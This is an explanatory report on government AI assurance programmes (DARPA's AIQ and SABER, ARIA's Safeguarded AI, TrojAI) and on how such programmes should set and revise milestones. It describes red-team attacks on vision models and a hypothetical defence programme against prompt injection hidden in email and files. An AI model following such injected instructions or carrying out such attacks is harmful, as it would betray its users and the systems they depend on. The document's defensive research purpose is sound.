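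The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee an AI system's capabilities. DARPA divided the problem into three levels:

1. For specific problems, the method uses a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others.
2. For classes of problems, it predicts how the model will do on a whole kind of task, such as logical reasoning, and on combinations of tasks.
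3. For what DARPA calls natural classes, it works backwards from a kind of task to the model design that suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, would be better at logical reasoning.

The work has two technical areas, and no organisation can work in both. Teams in the first, led by people such as mathematicians and statisticians, derive the results and write software to demonstrate them. Teams in the second test those results on a large scale.

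Among the tools DARPA suggested for the first level is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *y*)

Suppose the quality of a model's answers, scored from 0 to 1, can differ between two questions by at most *L* times the distance between them. If *L* is 2 and the model scores 0.9 on one question, it must score at least 0.7 on every question within a distance of 0.1, including questions nobody has tested. It is hard to find a useful measure of distance for an LLM. A single word such as "not" can reverse the right answer, so *L* may have to be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

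For specific problems, predictions have to be within 5 percent of the test value. This margin is harder to meet when a model rarely succeeds. A forecast can be anywhere from 76 to 84 percent if the model gets 80 percent of the questions right, but has to be between 9.5 and 10.5 percent if it gets 10 percent right. Because test results also vary by chance, even someone who knew the model's true success rate would need a test of about 380 questions to be within the margin 95 percent of the time if that rate were 80 percent, and about 13,800 if it were 10 percent.

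Meeting the target would be useful, but it wouldn't be a guarantee in the ordinary sense. An accurate forecast of a chatbot's average score on medical questions doesn't rule out a dangerous answer to one of them, and an attacker will look for that question. DARPA's metrics for the mathematicians are closer to such a guarantee, because they emphasise proving where generalisation is possible and where it isn't.

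AIQ has two 18-month phases. DARPA told bidders to assume a start on January 15, 2025, which puts the first evaluation in July 2026 and the end in January 2028. It isn't clear how the teams did in the first evaluation. Evaluators use open models such as Llama, and at least one other from a list that includes image models and Phi-2. Phi-2 came out in December 2023 and will be four years old when the programme ends. Its age matters less than it would in a programme that secured one kind of model, because AIQ's methods are supposed to be general, but a theory that works on Phi-2 may still fail on a much larger model.

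DARPA also funds work at the University of Maryland and New York University. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project on whether LLMs give consistent answers to reworded prompts, handle unfamiliar tasks and resist manipulation. The project's subject is close to AIQ's, but the university doesn't name the programme funding it.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

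ARIA changed the plan for Safeguarded AI in late 2025 and again in 2026, and publicly explained both changes. Ammann writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. The programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027.

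The gatekeeper idea needs a mathematical model of the surroundings, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof certificate, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as an argument that is efficient to check. Suppose a controller for an electricity grid cuts any error in the frequency, *e*, to 0.8*e* every second. A suitable certificate is

*V*(*e*) = *e*²

One second later its value is 0.64*e*², which is smaller unless the error was already zero. Engineers therefore know, without simulating the grid, that an error that starts below half a hertz will stay below half a hertz. Finding such a function is much harder when the controller is a neural network, but an AI system can search for one. A small, trusted program then checks the answer, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that found it.

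ARIA had split the work into tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning part, it planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools (ARIA, 2025). It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and the final call set a deadline of October 1, 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

ARIA then stopped the selection. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, programme director David Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He now expected AI companies to produce many of the required capabilities anyway. He was responding to a trend across four or five leading models, all of which had exceeded his expectations. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

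The £18 million went to the tools instead. They were originally for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but ARIA now also wants them to verify software and hardware, and to let people audit the work of groups of AI agents.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. First-round projects could finish as planned. In one of them, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

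Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. That is a political judgement, which faster AI progress alone would not have required. It also changed the programme's purpose from restricting how powerful AI acts in the world to using AI to write software with proofs of security, so that attackers, including those with their own AI, find fewer weaknesses. Both approaches could reduce harm, but even a perfectly verified firewall would not stop an AI system behind it from giving bad instructions to a power station.

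ARIA therefore rewrote Safeguarded AI's goal. Dropping the £18 million machine-learning grant seems sensible, since a public agency has little reason to fund something that much richer companies are about to build. But it inconvenienced the applicants, who had spent months on a competition that ARIA abandoned close to its deadline. The change may also confuse readers of the programme's documents, because "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2025 but means applications in the new thesis.

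The tools are now fully funded, and some of the theory projects have closed while others continue. A call for cybersecurity projects ran until July 1, 2026, but the winners are still to be announced, according to the latest version of ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. The short cycles suit a programme whose director intends to keep revising what counts as ambitious. They also leave room to correct mistakes, which matters because the plan still depends on AI agents remaining reasonably steerable, and Ammann lists that among the open questions.

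### SABER and the vision problem

Some of DARPA's later work stayed close to the older programmes. The nearest successor to Assured Autonomy is ANSR (Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), which combines trained networks with explicit rules. On an unmanned ship, for example, a network might identify an approaching vessel and a written rule might determine which vessel gives way. Engineers can check the rule by established methods, which leaves fewer tasks in which the network could make an error, but they still can't prove that the network will recognise every vessel.

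SABER returns to GARD's subject, attacks on AI that recognises things. The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that most earlier research made the attacker's job too easy by assuming access to the model's weights and complete control of its input. On a battlefield, the attacker has to steal or guess the weights, and a printed patch has to work despite glare, bad weather and a constantly changing camera angle. Laboratory results therefore give an upper limit on the damage, and nobody knows how close a real attack would come to it. The programme manager's slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), call the operational risks "unknown".

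To measure them, SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the attacker. Its members use physical objects such as patches, feed models inputs designed to fool them, break into computers and interfere electronically with sensors, often combining these methods. GARD's testers added attacks after researchers published them, whereas SABER's red team develops new techniques itself and adopts others as they emerge. The team exists only for the programme, but DARPA wants it to become the pattern for a permanent one. Bastian hopes eventually to have an AI agent that studies a target and recommends which techniques to use.

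The schedule has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments:

- In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. The vehicle is likely to have ordinary and thermal cameras as well as laser scanning, radar and satellite positioning.
- In the second, it tries to make helicopter-style drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. These will probably rely on ordinary and thermal cameras.

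The attack has to work through the AI. Changing the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly counts, but taking over the steering directly does not. The red team receives no passwords or weights in advance.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

ARTE = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights θ sum to 1. A higher score means a more effective red team. The targets are improvements of 10, 20 and 40 percent on the score from the first month, when the team uses only existing techniques.

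Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the first month, an attack leaves the vehicle at 80 percent of its normal speed, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. ARTE is then 1/(0.48 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 1.47, so the final target is about 2.06. If time and cost stay the same, the red team has to cut the vehicle's speed to about 48 percent of normal. But if the team instead makes the original attack almost instant and free, ARTE approaches 1/0.48, or 2.08, which meets the target without slowing the vehicle any further.

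That isn't necessarily a flaw, since a cheap attack that an enemy can use everywhere may be more dangerous than an expensive one. But it means readers can learn little about how vulnerable the vehicle is from a 40 percent improvement without the separate values of *P*, *T* and *C*. An advantage of DARPA's relative targets over GARD's fixed ones is that nobody had to guess in advance how well the first attacks would work.

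DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out foundation models, including LLMs, and tells bidders to assume that a drone carries a small model that classifies what it sees. DARPA expects such small models to be widely used in military systems in the near term. Improving the vehicles' defences is also outside the programme, although the red team will pass on what it learns.

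LLMs only partly overtook programmes such as GARD. They changed what most people need from AI assurance, but they did not replace the small vision models in vehicles or make those models safe. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, DARPA was still starting a new programme on the problem, and Bastian's slides cite a 2017 paper on physical attacks against image models.

One can object that an agency asking for proposals has good reason to describe a risk as unknown. SABER's premise is also modest, because an unmeasured risk may turn out to be small. If patches and decoys rarely work outdoors, the problem GARD addressed will have mattered less than its designers feared, for reasons unrelated to LLMs. Proposals for SABER, a 24-month programme, were due in May 2025, so it should still be running in late 2026. The exercises' findings so far aren't established.

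SABER could be overtaken too. DARPA excluded foundation models from it based on a guess about what military vehicles will carry, much like the guesses it made in 2019. The guess has to hold for only two years, and DARPA stated it openly, so it should be easy to see if drone makers prove it wrong.

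## How to set milestones when the technology may change

SABER's designers had to guess how the technology would change over only two years, but the designers of a four-year programme must guess further ahead. If they guess wrong, the programme's managers can change only what the law and their contracts allow. Research on how agencies manage projects gives some idea of how they use that freedom, though hardly any of it concerns AI.

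### What an agency may change

US research agencies often buy a base period of work with options, which give the agency the right to buy further periods on agreed terms. TrojAI's planned second year was an option. Letting an option lapse is the easiest way to stop, because the team has no claim to the extra work. An agency that cancels a contract partway through a period normally has to pay the team's costs so far and the cost of winding down.

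The agency can also modify the statement of work. Only a contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, can do this, so a programme manager cannot change the contract alone. Both sides usually sign the modification, although standard clauses let the officer order some changes without the contractor's agreement and settle the price afterwards.

Any modification has to stay within the scope of the original competition. Otherwise the agency would be awarding new work without letting others bid, and a rival could challenge it. The usual test is whether the changed contract differs materially from the one that organisations competed for, which depends partly on what bidders could have expected. In *AT&T Communications v. Wiltel* (1993), a federal appeals court allowed the government to add much faster data lines to AT&T's contract for a federal telephone and data network, partly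 because the contract covered telecommunications broadly and included a clause on improving the service.

By that standard, DARPA could probably have added chatbots to GARD, whose solicitation listed text as an optional extra. It would have had a much weaker case for adding them to Assured Autonomy, because it had told bidders to expect vehicles.

Some agencies can also use a more flexible agreement called an Other Transaction. Most procurement regulations don't apply to it, so the two sides can write their own rules for changing milestones, stopping work or sharing patents. They have the freedom to change course later only if they negotiate it at the start. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) count such flexible contracting among the features that let DARPA's managers commit millions of dollars almost overnight.

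### How often ARPA-E changes milestones

Nobody outside DARPA or IARPA knows how often their managers change milestones. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics who had ever had internal access to DARPA's archives. The best figures come from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Energy Department runs in a similar way. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed anonymised records of its first six years for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The average award was $2.3 million, and initial project terms ranged from six months to four years.

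Each quarter, the team reports its progress and a programme director rates the project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track, a yellow one has missed milestones but can recover, and a red one has missed a major milestone and may not recover. After a miss, the director may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team succeeds too easily, the director may make later milestones harder.

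At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and in 17 percent this happened about once a year or more. The true share is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't reliably record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, projects gained $0.2 million and half a year. Directors seldom stopped one: 25 of 440 projects ended early, or about 6 percent. (Another passage in the assessment counts only 234 completed projects, which would put the share closer to 11 percent.)

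The ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

ARPA-E had no rule that two red quarters in a row would end a project. Such a rule would have stopped many projects, including some that recovered and ran to the end. About 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, and these were no more likely than the others to end early or finish on red.

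None of this evidence shows that changing milestones helps. Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but a rating can improve because the work improved or because the director deleted a milestone the team kept missing. To tell which happened, the agency would have needed to record why it changed each milestone, and the researchers would have needed a comparison group.

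A later analysis, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that ARPA-E staff changed schedules especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. Either staff correctly picked the weaker projects, or the cuts did damage. All four people who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* also worked on the National Academies' review, so these three accounts aren't independent.

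A bigger difficulty in applying the results to AI assurance is that ARPA-E's directors mostly responded to events inside a project, whereas new technology may overtake a programme whose teams meet every milestone. A GARD team could have earned a green rating for its work on images in every quarter of 2023, and a manager watching only for poor performance would have had no reason to step in.

### How fast to expect change

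Measurements published by OpenAI's chief scientist in November 2026 suggest how much the pace can vary within one programme. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on text from the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly, on average, it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

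METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate.

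The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, gives METR's current range as four to ten times, depending on the fit, and adds that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. That explanation fits the dates fairly well, and a one-off catch-up would be a poor basis for a forecast to 2030.

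Loss also misses much of what changed before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't reflect it.

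Other measures can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A programme that in 2023 had tied its schedule to loss would have seen little reason to change anything for nearly three years, while chatbots were turning into agents. Its planners would have done better to watch what people were using AI for.

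Tests can become outdated too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Five methods can help a programme cope with such changes, though each has drawbacks.

### Measuring against a baseline

An absolute target specifies a result, such as attacks succeeding at most 1 percent of the time. A relative target compares the result with what an existing method achieves on the same test, as one of GARD's two ratios did.

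Relative targets adjust when the system under test changes. Suppose an existing defence lets 40 percent of attacks through and a programme sets a target of a quarter of that, or 10 percent. If the testers switch to a newer model on which the old defence lets 60 percent through, the target becomes 15 percent without anyone having to renegotiate it.

The drawback is that a customer may find 15 percent unacceptable, however well it compares with the baseline. A baseline kept for four years also becomes easier to beat as methods improve, but if the programme always uses the best published defence, a company with far more money may publish one that no university team can beat. A solicitation can at least state how the baseline will be chosen and add an absolute target for the level of safety that users need.

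### Deciding the content of a stage later

TrojAI's agencies could add LLMs because they set the details of each stage as they went along. A programme can decide at the start how it will score results, how long each stage will last and which broad kinds of system it will cover, then name the specific models a few months before each stage begins. This gives the testers a good chance of using models that still matter.

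The drawback of that flexibility is that teams have to hire before they know what they will work on. A group may recruit three image specialists and then find that the next stage is about speech. Deciding late doesn't remove delays either, as TrojAI's slow start on LLMs showed.

A subtler drawback is that people who want the programme to succeed also choose how hard its tests will be, as TrojAI's testers did with their admission rules for LLMs. One remedy is to publish a rule for choosing models in advance, such as "the three open models that the sponsoring agency uses most". The rule can select unsuitable models, but the managers can't adjust it after they see how the teams are doing.

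### Making room for new attacks and new systems

A clause like GARD's, which admits newly published attacks, keeps the tests current but makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a defence stops 90 percent of attempts spread equally over ten attacks. A year later, the testers add five attacks, and an improved version stops 95 percent of attempts with the old ten but only 50 percent with the new five. Its overall score is

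(10 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.50) / 15 = 0.80

The score has dropped by ten points although the defence has improved. Testers can avoid this confusion by running the old attacks every year and reporting their results separately from those of the new attacks.

GARD's clause didn't add a new kind of system. Adding one usually takes money for different researchers, computers and test material. A manager who has committed the whole budget can get that money only by taking it from a team, so it makes sense to hold some back.

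A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose a manager can spend $10 million now on today's systems or hold it for a year. Count the value of spending it now as 1 if those systems still matter at the end of the programme and 0.2 if they don't. Waiting loses a tenth of the value through delay, but the manager then knows which systems matter, so the money is worth 0.9 in either case. If *p* is the chance of a shift, the expected value of spending now is

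(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*p*

This falls below 0.9 once *p* exceeds 0.125, so even a just over one-in-eight chance of a shift would justify waiting. Azoulay and colleagues cite economic research with the same logic, where the freedom to delay, drop, expand or redirect a project is more valuable when its results are more uncertain.

The manager can't hold back all the money, because early work produces the skills and software that work funded by the reserve will need. The manager also can't hold the reserve indefinitely, because the Defense Department normally has to commit research funds within two years. In the 1960s, ARPA (now DARPA) could move uncommitted "no-year money" into a later year, but a manager today would probably have to request the reserve in instalments.

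### Setting a date to decide whether to stop

A dated review forces somebody to decide whether the programme should continue, change or end, because without a date the people involved can always wait for the next result. This is an old idea at DARPA. Azoulay and colleagues describe how DARPA emphasised "go/no-go" milestones under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s, but relied more on choosing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s. Under Tether, missing such a milestone could end a project.

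Those reviewers judged whether a team had done what it promised. To catch outdated goals, reviewers also have to judge whether the goals are still worth pursuing. Someone other than the programme manager should make that judgement, because managers conceive their own programmes and so have good reason to defend them.

The power to stop a project is worth little if officials don't use it, and judging by ARPA-E's figures, they seem to much prefer extending projects to ending them. When they do stop something, much of the harm falls on other people. Graduate students lose funding halfway through a degree, and applicants may lose months of work, as happened when ARIA abandoned its £18 million competition.

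### A four-year programme from January 2027

A hypothetical $40 million programme on prompt injection funds research teams that try to stop AI agents from obeying instructions hidden in a user's email and files. The sponsor sets aside $10 million for testing, about the share that IARPA's former director estimated, and keeps $8 million in reserve. The teams share the other $22 million.

| Device | Fixed in January 2027 | Left open |
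|---|---|---|
| Relative target | Each year, a quarter of the baseline's attack success rate, and at most 0.1% by the end | Which defence is the baseline |
| Open stages | Four one-year stages, the scores and the rule for choosing agents | Which agents the testers use |
| New-attack clause | A core set of 20 attacks, plus anything public 90 days before a test | What researchers publish |
| Reserve | $8 million for kinds of agent not in the first stage | Which kinds, and who does the work |
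| Dated review | Every January, with a named official outside the programme | Whether to continue, change or stop |

The sponsor also requires a protected agent to complete at least 95 percent of the ordinary tasks it could complete without protection. Otherwise a team could win by making the agent ignore all email.

Suppose that in 2027 the best existing defence lets 20 percent of attacks through and one team's defence lets through 4 percent. The team beats the relative target of 5 percent, but few organisations would trust an agent with their email at that failure rate. By 2029, newer agents resist most attacks on their own, and the best existing defence lets through just 0.2 percent. The team's defence now lets through 0.08 percent, which meets the final absolute target but misses the relative target of 0.05 percent. Users would have a safe enough agent, mostly because of work by the company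 that built it, and the sponsor should consider spending the rest of its money on something else.

Low rates also take many attempts to confirm. If the true rate is 0.08 percent, testers need more than 50,000 attempts to show with reasonable confidence that it is below 0.1 percent. They can run that many only if software, rather than a person, can judge each outcome, for example by checking whether the agent sent a file to the wrong address.

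In 2028, companies might start letting agents from different suppliers pass work to one another, so that one agent could forward an attacker's instructions to the next. The sponsor could use the reserve to study this. To keep such work in scope, the 2027 solicitation should cover software agents that act on material from outsiders and list groups of agents as a possible later subject. Very broad wording would also be risky, because a sponsor that promised to secure "AI agents" but tested only email assistants for four years would have narrowed its goal.

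At each review, the official asks whether the teams are meeting their targets, whether the agents in the tests resemble those the sponsor uses or plans to buy, and whether AI companies would do the work anyway. At the rate METR found after February 2026, one year reduces the loss by as much as seven years did before, so a single review in January 2029 could come much too late. Annual reviews are frequent for basic research, but if gw is right and the pace slows, the extra reviews will have wasted only a few weeks.

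### The case for leaving goals alone

A manager who can keep changing a target can call almost any result a success. This can't be ruled out at ARPA-E, because nobody recorded why directors deleted milestones. A fixed target, such as GARD's requirement to recover 95 percent of the lost accuracy, at least lets outsiders judge whether a programme has failed.

Fixed tests also let researchers measure progress over many years. Researchers know how much verification tools have improved because they have kept using the same small ACAS Xu networks. TrojAI, by contrast, changed its models, its trojans and its main measure, so its results from 2020 to 2024 can't be shown as a single trend.

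Reviewers can also favour fashionable topics. In early 2023, a reviewer might easily have told GARD's teams to drop images and work on chatbots. But two years later, DARPA started SABER, a programme on attacks against small vision models.

Annual reviews probably harm theoretical work most. GARD was meant to explain why models are vulnerable at all, and a mathematician who has to justify that work every year will be tempted to choose a problem that can be solved before the next review. The National Academies' assessment cites research by Gustavo Manso, who argued that exploring new ideas requires tolerance of failure and long time horizons, while strict rules for stopping work suit small improvements to known technology.

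A fixed number can even guide a whole industry. In 2010, ARPA-E required applicants to its GRIDS energy storage programme to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues write that this figure became the industry's usual benchmark.

These are good reasons to keep some things fixed, but they don't all support fixing the same things. The GRIDS target for the price of storage lasted because it described what buyers wanted and applied to any kind of battery. GARD's figure for still images applied to only one kind of input. A limit on how often an agent obeys an attacker is closer to the GRIDS target, although testers would still have to decide which attacks count.

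The evidence on researchers' freedom also supports fixed goals less than it first appears to. Azoulay and colleagues cite a comparison between scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them choose and change their own direction, and similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. The Howard Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers. This supports giving theorists time and independence, which they lack both when a target is fixed for four years and when an official changes it every January. In the imaginary programme, the sponsor could give $3 million of the teams' money to theorists for the full four years, exempt them from the annual targets and accept that some of their results may concern systems that few people still use.

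The sponsor could also keep reporting results for the original 2027 agents and the core set of 20 attacks until the programme ends. Rerunning an existing test costs little, and if the managers later adopt an easier goal, outsiders can still see how the teams did on the original one.
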